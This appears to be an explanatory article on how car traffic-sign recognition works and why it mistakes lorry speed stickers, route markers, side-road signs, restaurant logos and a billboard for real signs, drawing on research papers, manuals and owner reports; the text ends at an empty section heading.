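# How driving systems mistake adverts, logos and stray numbers for road signs

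## How a car reads a speed limit and where errors enter

Many modern cars have traffic sign recognition, which finds road signs in camera images and reports their meaning to the driver or to other vehicle functions. It mostly reads speed limits, though some versions also report stop signs, no-entry signs and overtaking bans. It is a driver assistance system, a type of function that warns the driver or controls speed or steering while the driver stays responsible.

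Drivers have reported cars treating a speed sticker on a lorry, a restaurant's logo or a number in an advert as a road sign. Researchers have deliberately caused related errors by altering real signs or by showing pictures of signs where there were no real ones. How much an error matters depends on whether the model only displays the wrong icon or also slows the car down.

### From the camera image to a number

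The visible parts of the system are a camera on the windscreen, near or behind the inside mirror, and an icon in the instrument cluster, on the central screen or in a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*). The software between them works in several steps, and each can fail in a different way.

Suppose a car approaches a sign with a limit of 80. At 200 metres, the sign can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels in the camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at the chipmaker Qualcomm and tested their system on recordings from more than 60 countries. The first model to process the image is the detector, which marks where a sign may be. It has to mark uncertain candidates too, because later steps only process what it marks.

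*Real-time Recognition of U.S. Speed Signs*, published by Keller, Sprunk and colleagues in 2008, described an early recogniser that began by searching for upright rectangles, the shape of a US speed limit sign. This search was set to catch 98% of real signs, and at that setting it also accepted 48% of random image patches without a sign. A stricter filter then checked the remaining rectangles for the pattern of light and dark typical of a speed sign. On test images, it let through 0.01% of the patches without a sign.

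The remaining regions go to the classifier, which assigns each one a sign type from a fixed list. Keller and colleagues straightened the cut-out image and compared it with the typical appearance of each speed limit. On single images, this method gave the wrong limit 8.6% of the time. Classifiers usually give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer, but the score is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right. If the list has no entry for "not a sign", the classifier assigns a sign type to every region it receives, even a shop logo.

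A car passes a sign slowly enough for its camera to photograph it many times. Tracking links the marked regions in successive frames into one object, so the software can combine its readings. Keller and colleagues used a majority vote. If most frames gave 35, the system answered 35, even if it misread a few frames. On a new set of recordings, the vote was wrong for only two of the 79 signs the system detected.

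Tracking also discards things that look like a sign for only a frame or two. Lazar and colleagues tested this on sequences they had chosen for their difficulty. With the detector alone, 66% of the reported signs were real (the precision) and the system found 73% of the real signs (the recall). A standard tracker raised precision to 72% but lowered recall to 69%, because it also dropped real signs that grew too quickly in the image for it to follow. Their own tracker, which models that growth, reached 71% precision and 74% recall.

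Once the car has a well-supported reading of 80, it still has to decide whether the sign applies to it in its lane. Lazar and colleagues check whether the sign is within 5 metres of the nearest lane and inside an area that they derive from the lanes. These two rules caught 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs they accepted were relevant. The full system missed only 0.49% of signs over 2,500 hours of varied driving, so deciding whether a sign applies appears to be much harder than finding it.

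Many cars then apply map fusion, which combines the limit read by the camera with the limit stored in a digital map. Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, set out a simple version in 2008. For each sign type *l* the system multiplies two numbers and picks the type with the largest product:

p(x | l) × P(l | m)

Here *x* is the camera image and *m* is the map data for the road. The left-hand factor is the classifier's score for a sign, and the right-hand factor is a weight for how well that sign would fit the road. The paper's example is an 80 sign on a German motorway with its digits slightly off-centre. From the image alone, the classifier gave "60" a score of 0.50 and "80" a score of 0.45, so it misread the sign. The map listed 80 for that stretch. The sign that agreed with the map got a weight of 1 and other plausible limits got 0.7, which lowered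 "60" to 0.35, left "80" at 0.45 and made the combined answer correct.

With these weights the camera can still override the map, but only if its top-scoring limit scores more than about 1.4 times as high as the map's. A heavier weight on the map would suppress more misreadings, but it would also suppress correct readings at roadworks and under variable electronic signs, where the map is wrong. Bahlmann and colleagues showed one example and left systematic measurement for later, so 0.7 is only a setting that worked for them.

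The map is not always an independent check, because some maps are built from the sign detections of passing cars. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates that process and includes false signs from poles, billboards and parts of buildings among the errors that the mapping has to handle.

### Four errors under one name

A wrong speed limit can have four different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others. Press reports tend to call every case a misread sign.

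The car may have misread the number on a real sign, like the 80 on the motorway that came out as 60. This is a classifier error, and it was already uncommon on ordinary signs in early systems. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) reports a test on 281 speed limit signs in French video. The system failed on 11% of them, mostly by missing the sign, and reported a wrong number in under 1% of cases.

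Motorway exits can cause a different error, in which the car correctly reads a sign meant for other traffic. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, discuss a main road with a limit of 80 and an exit lane with a limit of 50. A small arrow plate under the 50 sign restricts it to the exit. If a car staying on the main road misses the plate, it will show 50, however well it recognises digits.

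Bargeton and colleagues also came across the reverse case during test drives. Their car had taken the exit, where the limit was 50. The camera picked up the main road's 80 sign on the left, and a position error made the map give 80 as well. Both sources gave the same wrong limit, so no weighting of one against the other could have produced the right one. To fix this, they added a third source, a detector for lane changes, and some simple rules. The system ignores an exit-lane sign unless the car then moves into that lane, and once the car is on the exit, it accepts only lower limits. This worked in the handful of typical situations they tried. They did not settle how to handle a sign standing between two parallel roads.

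A car can also misread objects that are not road signs. A lorry may carry a round sticker on its tailgate with the number 80, the top speed for its class. The sticker has the shape and digits of a sign, and a car driving behind films it for minutes, so a majority vote over many frames strengthens the false reading. Map fusion helps only when the number is implausible for the road. In the scheme of Bahlmann and colleagues, a 30 on a motorway gets a weight of zero, but an 80 on a motorway with a mapped limit of 120 gets 0.7. If no real sign is in view, there is no better candidate to replace the 80.

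Finally, the car may read the right sign correctly and not act on it, sometimes by design. According to *Auto set speed change*, a page of Kia's owner's manual, the cruise control adjusts to new limits only on roads with a limit above 45 mph. When a driver leaves a 55 mph road for a 30 mph village, the display can show the correct limit while the cruise control does not adjust to it. A passenger could easily mistake this for a recognition error.

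In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with "Full Self-Driving Beta", software that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which Tesla completed for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists four situations in which the software might break traffic rules. In one, the software adjusts the car's speed in zones with changing limits, "based on detected speed limit signage" or on the driver's own speed setting. The notice, as quoted by Fortune (2023), said the system might "respond insufficiently" to such changes. Nothing in the report suggests that the cars misread the numbers. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis, reported 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries.

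### What the car does with a wrong limit

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a road with that limit and falsely reads a limit of 50, a display-only system shows the driver the wrong icon. A driver who knows the road will hardly notice. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* is display-only. It shows the sign on the instrument panel or a head-up display and leaves any response to the driver.

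Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) goes further. It determines the speed limit and warns the driver or restrains the car when the car exceeds it. The EU made ISA compulsory for new vehicle types from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2021). The rules call the limit the car has determined, right or wrong, the "perceived speed limit", and the Council of the European Union uses this term to define the display function. The European Union (2023) lists four possible responses: a stepwise warning by sound, a stepwise warning by vibration, haptic feedback, and speed control. With the sound warning, the most familiar of the four, the false 50 makes the car beep at a driver who is within the real limit.

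Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some versions take the set speed from the recognised limit. Kia's *Changing the set speed* describes a cautious version, in which an arrow appears on the display and the driver can accept the new limit with a switch on the steering wheel. A false 50 then has no effect until the driver confirms it. Ford offers an automatic version, which changes the set speed to 50 mph if it detects a 50 mph limit. Ford's Canadian site adds that the car slows by itself for a sign below the set speed and resumes at the next sign, and that the driver can set a tolerance or switch the function off. With this version, a false 50 slows a car from 100 to 50 in moving traffic, and the driver behind sees no reason for it.

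If a false reading is too high, the display again only shows the wrong icon. Under ISA, a speeding driver may not get a warning they should have had, and drivers are unlikely to complain about a warning they never received. A cruise control that follows the limit upwards may accelerate.

A misread speed limit can also persist after the sign is out of view. Honda's display keeps showing a limit until the car has travelled a preset distance or turned at a junction with its indicator on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the memory of four production car models from leading brands in the US. They parked the car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four models responded in every trial as though the sign were still there.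 This memory helps when a truck blocks the view of a real sign at the last moment, but it also means that a car may respond to a false sign it saw for only a second.

### One false alarm every 42 seconds

A system can read most speed signs correctly and still raise frequent false alarms. The 2008 system of Keller and colleagues recognised 96.3% of the 80 speed signs in a test, missing one and misreading two. In the same test it raised a false alarm every 42 seconds, a rate of about 86 an hour.

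The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The recognition rate covers only signs, and a car passes few of them, while false alarms can come from anything else in the picture. If the filter that passes 0.01% of sign-free patches had to process a thousand patches per frame at 11 frames a second, about one patch per second would get through, and tracking would have to remove nearly all of them.

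The recordings lasted only 673 seconds, so the rate is based on about 16 false alarms. Keller and colleagues started each recording when a sign came into view and stopped it after the car had passed, so the recordings contain 80 signs in eleven minutes, far more than a normal drive would. Even with so many real signs, roughly one in six of the objects that the system took for speed signs was something else. If false alarms continued at the same pace on a road with one sign every two minutes, they would outnumber real signs by about three to one. Nobody measured this, and stretches of road without signs may have fewer rectangles that confuse the system.

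Keller and colleagues named false alarms as the next problem to solve and proposed rejecting candidates with a low confidence score. Later designs added evidence from outside the sign's face. Lazar and colleagues use maps, lane changes and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Real signs are flat and have a coating that reflects the light strongly, which helps to distinguish them from other objects and to tell their front from their back. Lazar and colleagues also compare the position, distance and orientation of a speed disc and a larger information board to test whether the disc sits inside the board, and get this right for 99% of such discs.

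Designers can also reduce false alarms by accepting more missed signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a recogniser for roadworks that prioritises being right when it reports a sign. In about 35 minutes of driving, it produced one false positive and no wrong speeds. It recognised 21 of the 39 speed limit signs on the route and missed the rest mainly in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. The test is too small, and its roads too different, for a direct comparison with the 2008 results.

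## Numbers on lorries, route markers and side-road signs read as limits

Car manufacturers list speed stickers on lorries among the causes of wrong readings. Honda's CR-V manual, on ManualsLib, warns that the car may show a wrong limit, or a sign that does not exist, when a lorry in front has a speed limit sticker on its back. Kia's Niro manual, also on ManualsLib, mentions passing buses and trucks with speed stickers. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists any sign attached to another vehicle and warns that the function may also fail to control the driving speed properly.

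In its service information for the 2009 7 Series, BMW says that signs on trucks can cause wrong readings, particularly when the truck is stationary or when the car is overtaking or following it. Operation CHARM, a free archive of repair manuals, has a copy titled *Restrictions In Road Sign Detection (Speed Limit Information)*.

All three manufacturers also warn about signs for a neighbouring road. Honda's example is a speed limit sign where a side road meets a main road, and Kia's is a sign between the main carriageway and an exit. The third warning they share is about boards that resemble signs. Honda mentions signboards and structures of a similar colour or shape, and Kia mentions numbers or pictures on other signs. BMW says its system cannot tell general signposts from speed limit signs, and lists exit numbers, weight limits for bridges, recommended speeds, military signposts and information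 panels at borders.

The American list, Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, repeats the warnings about side roads and signboards and adds school zones, but leaves out lorry stickers. Honda gives no reason, but such stickers may be less common on American lorries.

None of these lists includes how often the errors happen. Manufacturers also have a legal interest in long lists, and Kia's, for example, includes speed bumps and new roads. The BMW text is probably the best evidence of a recurring problem, because it is for technicians who have to decide whether a customer's complaint is a defect or a known limitation.

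### Why lorries carry speed discs

French law requires a vehicle with its own speed limit because of its weight or use to show that limit at the rear. OPPBTP, the accident prevention body of the French construction industry, reproduces the rule in *Article R413-13 du Code de la route* (2022). A vehicle of between 3.5 and 12 tonnes must carry two discs, one with 90 and one with 80, and a driver without them risks a fine of up to €150.

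There are two discs because the limit depends on the road. According to OPPBTP's *Article R413-8 du Code de la route* (2022), lorries over 3.5 tonnes may drive at 90 km/h on motorways, generally at 80 on other roads and at 50 in towns. Articulated lorries over 12 tonnes are limited to 60 on ordinary roads. For vehicles over 12 tonnes carrying dangerous goods, OPPBTP's *Article R413-9 du Code de la route* sets limits of 80 on motorways and 60 on most other roads. Passenger cars can also carry a disc, since OPPBTP's *Article R413-7 du Code de la route* (2022) limits vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes with studded tyres to 90 and requires a disc on the lower left of the rear.

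These numbers are all also ordinary road limits. The French test in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* covered 12 limits, including 50, 60, 80 and 90. A recogniser therefore cannot use the number to rule out a disc, and a car behind a French lorry may have both a 90 and an 80 in view when neither applies to it.

The rules elsewhere are harder to establish. The car-tuning site tuningblog.eu, a weak source on law, reports that the stickers have no legal meaning in Germany, but that some other countries require them so that police can see how fast a lorry may go. Lorries cross borders, so the stickers also appear where no local rule requires them. A motorist's anecdote in the lorry drivers' forum thread *Speed Limit stickers* describes Polish and Slovak lorries in the UK with two to five stickers each, from 50 to 90 km/h. British signs are in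 miles per hour, so a car there could read a 50 km/h sticker (about 31 mph) as a 50 mph limit.

### Route markers, school zones and other official numbers

Many numbers on official signs are unrelated to speed. Mapillary automatically labels road signs in street-level photographs that people upload. In the forum thread *Traffic Sign ID/Detection*, a user reported that it had labelled the markers for Maryland state routes 27, 30, 31 and 88 as speed limits. The user did not say which limit it had assigned to each.

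A Maryland route marker is easy to confuse with an American speed limit sign because both combine a number with words. The speed limit sign is a white rectangle with "SPEED LIMIT" in small letters above a large number. In a small or blurred image of either sign, the number may be legible when the wording is not. Someone in the thread pointed out that people can recognise the route marker by the word "Maryland" and by the separate plate above it with a compass direction. Nobody in the thread measured the error rate, but another user guessed that more than 10% of Mapillary's sign labels were wrong and that text signs were the worst, and complained that there was no way to flag errors.

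Checking the number itself would help with some of these markers. All the speed limits in the LISA dataset, a large collection of American road sign images, are multiples of five, so a system could reject 27, 31 and 88 as limits. This works only if the classifier reads the actual digits. If it has to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include 88, it may output 80 or 85, which the check would accept. The check would also accept the 30 on a Route 30 marker, because 30 is a multiple of five.

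Where speed limit signs include words, checking for those words is more reliable. The roadworks recogniser in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* uses text recognition over several frames to find "Speed Limit" or "MPH" together with the digits. Its developers also trained the detector on background images with similar signs and banners so that it would learn to ignore them. A word check could exclude route markers, exit numbers and bridge weights in the US. It helps little in Europe, where a standard speed limit sign has a number but no words, much like the disc on a lorry.

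School zones cause a different error, because the number really is a speed limit but applies only at certain times. A Tesla owner wrote on an owners' forum that the car read a sign setting a 25 mph limit while its yellow light is on as a 25 mph limit at all times. Another owner reported driving on a winding Californian highway with a 55 mph limit when the car passed a sign and switched the limit to 30. Autopilot, which controls steering and speed, then would not go above 35 mph. Both reports are anecdotes without logs or video. The second is more serious because the wrong number restricted the car's speed.

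An early BMW system could read additional symbols for wet roads, rain, snow and trucks, according to BMW service information on Operation CHARM, and it applied the wet-road limit only when the wipers were on. It took limits for certain times of day from the navigation data, which would cover a school zone with fixed hours but not one where the limit depends on whether a light is flashing. It ignored every other additional symbol and displayed the limit as if it applied unconditionally.

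### A test based on motion

A lorry usually moves and a road sign does not, and this difference is visible to a single camera. The width of an object in the image is

w = f × W / Z

where *W* is its real width, *Z* its distance and *f* a constant of the camera. When the distance falls from 50 metres to 10, the image becomes five times as wide. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second, so it closes those 40 metres on a roadside sign in 1.4 seconds. The table compares this with speed discs on lorries.

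| Object, seen from a car at 100 km/h | Closing speed | Time from 50 m to 10 m | Width in the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadside sign | 100 km/h | 1.4 s | grows fivefold |
| Disc on a lorry the car follows at a constant distance | 0 km/h | never gets there | stays the same |
| Disc on a lorry the car overtakes | 10 km/h | 14 s | grows fivefold |
| Disc on a parked lorry | 100 km/h | 1.4 s | grows fivefold |

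To use this, the system needs to calculate how fast the image of a stationary object should grow, which depends on the object's distance. Lazar and colleagues point out that a single picture cannot separate size from distance, since a small disc nearby looks the same as a large sign further away. But the car also measures how far it has travelled. If a stationary object's image grows by a factor *g* while the car covers a distance *d*, the remaining distance is *d* / (*g* − 1).

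For the roadside sign this gives 40 / 4 = 10 metres, which is correct. While overtaking the lorry, the car travels 400 metres in the 14 seconds, so the formula gives 100 metres although the disc is 10 metres away. Using that distance, the system calculates a width of 2 metres for a disc that is 20 centimetres wide, and it can reject the disc because no ordinary speed limit sign is that large. If the disc did not grow at all, the formula would give an infinite distance.

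The test gets weaker as the lorry gets slower. If the lorry is climbing a hill at 20 km/h, the calculated width is only 25% too large, and real signs vary in size by more than that. The test cannot reject a disc on a parked lorry, because the disc moves through the image like a roadside sign. The test also doesn't work while the car is standing in a queue, because stationary objects don't grow in the image then.

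Of BMW's three situations, a motion test could reject the disc when the car follows or overtakes a truck at speed, but not when the truck is stationary. Kia's case, in which a truck passes the car, should be the easiest to reject, because the disc shrinks in the image as the truck pulls away, while a sign ahead never shrinks as the car drives towards it. Kia lists the case anyway, which suggests that the Niro did not use such a test, or that it displayed the limit before the test could take effect.

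Some systems already make the necessary measurements. Lazar and colleagues' tracker records how fast each sign grows in the image, and a car could use their lidar to detect directly that a disc is not approaching at the speed of a fixed object.

### Tracking removes flicker but keeps a steady disc

In *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) examined how much tracking helps. They took a type of detector that had done extremely well on German signs and trained it on American ones. The detector found 93.6% of stop signs and 89.2% of yellow, diamond-shaped warning signs, with 0.09 false positives per frame for each type. It found only 47.7% of speed limit signs and produced 1.64 false positives per frame, which would be about 25 per second at 15 frames per second.

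The researchers blamed the design of the signs, because a white rectangle has no distinctive colour or shape. Many of the false detections "could be anything". The signs the detector missed were often perfectly clear.

They then added a tracker and ran it on video with 139 stop and warning signs. The tracker reported a sign only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, and dropped it after more than two frames without a detection. It followed 136 of the 139 signs and left three false tracks, so it removed almost all the false positives. They did not try it on speed limit signs, because the detector found too few of them. The result is good evidence for tracking in general, but speed limit signs had by far the most false positives, and it does not show that tracking would have reduced them.

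The three-frame rule works because most false detections are brief. If the detector mistakes a patch of hedge for a sign in one frame out of ten, and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But the hedge looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the errors tend to repeat and the rule is somewhat less effective than this.

A disc on a lorry passes this filter as easily as it passes a majority vote. If the detector accepts the disc in 95% of frames, the chance that it accepts the first three in a row is 0.95³, or 86%, and a car that follows the lorry for ten seconds has many more chances to record three in a row.

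Stricter rules of this type do not solve the problem. The roadworks recogniser requires 15 consecutive frames and the same limit in at least 80% of them, which a clean disc on a lorry easily satisfies. A longer minimum would mainly exclude real signs, because at 15 frames per second a car travelling at 100 km/h captures only about 21 frames between 50 and 10 metres from a sign, while a disc on a lorry can stay in view for minutes. An upper limit on the time in view would better distinguish discs from real signs, but the car would already have displayed the wrong number by the time the limit took effect.

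The system in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* reported no false signs after tracking and validation in 150 minutes of French daytime video. However, the researchers had selected those minutes around moments when speed limit signs were visible, so the video may contain few long stretches behind a lorry, which is where a steady false reading would appear.

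Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi improved the detection of speed limit signs considerably in a follow-up paper, *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (2015). They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false positives. Speed limit signs stayed below 90, against about 96 for stop signs and 99 for warning signs, and the researchers still called detecting them an open problem. The same detectors scored above 99 on the class of round European signs that includes speed limits. Round signs are easier to find because few other roadside objects look like them, though a speed disc on a lorry does.

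Møgelmose and colleagues also suggested combining sign detection with vehicle detection, to interpret signs together with the surrounding traffic. They were thinking of situations such as merging lanes, but the combination would also help with discs on lorries. If the system detects the back of a lorry and the disc stays within the lorry's outline for the whole approach, the system can ignore the disc, whether the lorry is moving or parked. It would need an exception for maintenance vehicles that carry a genuine temporary limit.

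### Deciding which road, lane or vehicle a sign applies to

Neither motion nor tracking helps with side-road signs, which are real, stationary and correctly read.

*Navigational Rule Derivation*, a 2016 paper on finding the effect of signs on a road network, simulates a driver who arrives at a junction and looks along each outgoing road in turn. The first version of the program assigned every sign in the field of view to the road the driver was looking along. The same sign could be in view along several roads, so the program produced many false rules. The final version first collects all the signs around the junction, then decides which road each one belongs to.

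Lazar and colleagues (2026) apply a sequence of filters instead. Besides checking the distance from the lane, they ignore signs more than 100 metres ahead, a distance that leaves 3.3 seconds to react at 108 km/h. They also discard signs facing away from the car. A classifier then checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's path. The geometric filters suit signs on neighbouring roads, but they would do little against a lorry disc, which is directly above the road, close to the car and facing it.

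A plate below a speed-limit sign sometimes shows that the limit applies only to an exit lane. *Recognition of End-of-Speed-Limit and Supplementary Signs for Improved Speed Limit Support* describes a method that searches for a rectangle under each recognised speed limit and passes any it finds to a small neural network. The method correctly detected 78% of the French exit-lane plates.

Newer research uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) includes an example with a 70 km/h limit above a 50 km/h limit marked with a goods-vehicle symbol. The question is whether the driver may go at 50 or at 70. The model answer is that any speed up to 70 is allowed, because the 50 limit applies only to goods vehicles and the driver's vehicle is not one. A recogniser that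 reads only digits would have no basis for choosing between the two limits.

In *Reasoning to Regulate*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for a model to work out which lanes a sign governs than to read the sign. They used MapDR, a public benchmark of real traffic scenes in which a model must extract a sign's rules and match them to lanes. One version of the vision-language model Qwen-VL extracted rules with 89% precision, but only 39% of its answers were right when the lanes had to be correct too. RuleVLM, an earlier model built for the task, read the signs equally well and scored 64% on rules and lanes together.

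Luo and colleagues trained their model to explain its reasoning before it answered. A larger model wrote explanations, then revised them once given the correct lanes. A second model tried to find the right lanes from each explanation, and the researchers kept only the 4,517 of 11,060 examples where it succeeded. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct rules and lanes. The model scored 72% overall, although it extracted the rules slightly less well than RuleVLM.

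Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which raised the overall score, a combination of precision and recall, from 0.642 to 0.671 without the explanations and to 0.723 with them. Explanations without reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.564. Even the best version got more than a quarter of its answers wrong. The task was easier than on the road in one respect, because the model received the sign already marked and cropped and so did not have to work out whether a number belonged to a sign.

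A system that has matched a sign to the correct lane must also retain the rule once the sign is out of view. *Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that maps the lanes and attaches the rules to them at the same time, then carries the rules forward as the car moves. If the model attaches a limit of 50 to the exit lane, a car that stays on the main road could keep its limit of 80 without a separate rule for exits. The model would also carry forward a limit attached to the wrong lane.

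## Restaurant logos and a billboard read as no-entry and stop signs

Lorry discs and route markers carry official numbers, but cars have also reacted to restaurant logos and a picture on a billboard, which have no meaning in traffic law. A Honda showed a no-entry warning outside a ramen restaurant, a Tesla slowed for a Burger King sign, and another Tesla stopped in the road for a billboard. A driver photographed or filmed each error, and nobody had designed the objects to fool a car.

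### Hondas outside a ramen restaurant

On 4 December 2017, the owner of a Honda N-BOX, a small car sold in Japan, posted a photo of a no-entry sign on the car's display. The car had mistaken the logo of Tenkaippin, a ramen chain, for the sign. Another driver, who posts as Yukiesu, had heard that some Hondas gave a no-entry warning near these restaurants but assumed it was untrue. On 12 September 2018, Yukiesu posted a photo taken from the driver's seat outside a Tenkaippin, showing the warning on the dashboard. SoraNews24, a news site about Japan, reported both posts and noted that Yukiesu's car was stationary in the car park.

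Neither driver reported that the car braked. Honda's *標識認識機能*, the page on sign recognition in a Japanese owner's manual, describes a function that only displays signs. These are speed limit, stop and no-entry signs, and signs that ban crossing the centre line to overtake. For stop and no-entry signs, the function works only up to about 60 km/h. The no-entry icon disappears when the car passes the sign without entering or turns at a junction with its indicator on.

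If Yukiesu's car followed the same rules, that could explain why it still showed the warning while parked. The camera probably recognised the logo as the car drove up, and the car then stopped before passing it.

Honda has a good reason to keep no-entry signs on the list, although removing them would end the confusion. *交通標識認識システムの普及促進*, a presentation by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), recommends traffic sign recognition partly as a measure against wrong-way driving. Some models sound an alarm as well as showing a warning when the car passes a no-entry sign, so on those models a misread logo could set off the alarm as the driver passes the restaurant.

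SoraNews24 reported no response from Honda or Tenkaippin, and neither company appears to have commented publicly since. Honda does give a general caution about objects that resemble signs, and the examples in its Japanese manual include signboards, advertising banners and electronic displays, so a Honda dealer could treat the Tenkaippin warning as a known limitation.

### A Tesla and a Burger King sign

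In April 2020, Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which slows the car to a stop at traffic lights and stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, a group of early testers received it on 16 April and other owners about a week later. In the first version, the driver had to press the gear stalk or touch the accelerator to continue through a junction.

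Soon after the release, one owner posted a video of his car reacting to a roadside Burger King sign as if it were a stop sign. According to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021), the car started to slow down on a 40 mph road and then carried on. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the car slowed to a stop. Business Insider's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

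The advertising agency Publicis Latvia heard about the error in May 2020 and built a campaign around it, according to its entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards (2021). For one day, 23 June, Burger King offered a free Whopper to owners of "smart cars". To get one, the car had to stop at a Burger King and the driver had to post a photo or video with two hashtags (Teslarati, 2020). The agency estimated that more than 10 million people read or heard about the campaign within a week.

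Despite the publicity, the campaign produced little new evidence. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reports that several Tesla owners posted pictures with the hashtags, but none reproduced the error. They didn't need to, because a photo of a car parked outside the restaurant was enough to get a burger. The agency's entry mentions footage from "drivers", but Gizmodo Australia traces the advert to one Model 3 owner's video. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) also treated the campaign's claims with caution. The evidence for an actual fault therefore comes largely from one video, and nobody has published data from the car that would confirm what it detected.

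Tesla acknowledges this type of error in *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Model S manual, which still describes the function as a beta version and warns that it may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly. At a traffic light, the driver can cancel the stop by briefly pressing the accelerator. At a stop sign, pressing it has no effect until the car has stopped, because Tesla designed the car never to drive through a stop sign without stopping. This is sensible at real stop signs, but it removes the driver's easiest way to correct the car when it detects a false one.

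### A stop sign on a school-bus billboard

Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on the same stretch of road, where there was no stop sign. After a few drives, he worked out that the car was reacting to a roadside billboard with a large picture of a stop sign. He posted about it on 14 April 2021, addressing Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy. According to Futurism, a follow-up video shows the car, with Autopilot on, braking from 35 mph to a stop in the middle of the road.

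Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* identifies the billboard as a reminder to drivers to stop for school buses. The stop sign appeared next to a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall at that scale.

This is the most serious of the three cases because a driver following at 35 mph covers nearly 16 metres every second and has no reason to expect the car in front to stop. It is also the best documented, because Weedman saw the error on several drives and then filmed it. A random misreading would be unlikely to recur at the same place, so the repetition suggests that the software consistently misread this picture and that combining many frames or waiting for a steadier detection would not have helped.

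### How much the pictures resembled real signs

Tenkaippin's logo, like a Japanese no-entry sign, is a red disc with a white horizontal bar, but the logo's bar is uneven, like a brush stroke. The likeness is obvious to people too when they see the two side by side. SoraNews24 suggests that the bar might be a cloud in front of the rising sun or the character for "one", and repeats a theory that the chain meant the logo as a no-entry sign for picky eaters.

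From a distance, the bar's uneven edge is hard to detect. If the logo is 10 pixels wide in the camera image, any bump smaller than a tenth of the logo's width blurs away. Size does not help much either, because Honda uses a camera with a single lens, and in a single picture a large logo on a building can look the same as a small sign nearby.

The Burger King sign is a much poorer match for a stop sign, which is a red octagon with a white border and the word "STOP". In 2020, Burger King's logo was two yellow-orange halves of a bun with red lettering between them and a blue crescent around the side. HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* describes the restaurant signs as circular, and Teslarati also gave the shape as the likely cause.

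A circle and an octagon are surprisingly similar in a small image. If both are *w* pixels wide, the corners of the octagon stick out beyond the circle by

(w / 2) × (1 / cos 22.5° − 1) ≈ 0.04 × w

which is less than half a pixel for a sign 10 pixels wide. A car that waits for a sharper image has less room to stop. At 40 mph, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 80 metres. If a sign is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, as in the example from Lazar and colleagues, it is 25 pixels wide at 80 metres, and its corners stick out by one pixel. The car has to start braking on the basis of that image. At 20 metres the corners stick out by four pixels, and the lettering and the colours of the bun should be much clearer.

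This fits what the Tesla did on the 40 mph road. It began to slow down and then continued, perhaps because the sign looked less like a stop sign as the car got closer. Tesla has not published what the software detected in each frame, so other explanations are possible. Nor does this explain why the classifier labelled the logo a stop sign at all, which has more to do with the limited list of labels such a model can give.

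On Weedman's road, getting closer would instead have made the classifier more likely to report a stop sign, because the billboard showed an accurate picture of one. The system's mistake was to treat a correctly identified picture as an instruction. Jalopnik called the recognition impressive, given that the billboard was unlit. Researchers have deliberately caused similar errors, for example by briefly showing a stop sign on a digital billboard.

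A motion test would not reject the billboard, because a billboard is as stationary as a road sign, but a size test might. If the picture enlarged a 1.8-metre police officer to Jalopnik's figure of 20 feet (6.1 metres), and enlarged the stop sign by the same factor, a 75-centimetre sign would be about 2.5 metres wide, which is wider than any ordinary stop sign. But the size test would accept a smaller picture on the same billboard if the stop sign in it was about life size.

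Looking for a post doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article about Tesla's training methods, points out that construction workers wave stop signs and school buses carry them. A car that ignored stop signs without posts would ignore these too, and could hit a child crossing in front of a bus.

### Why a map did not prevent the stop

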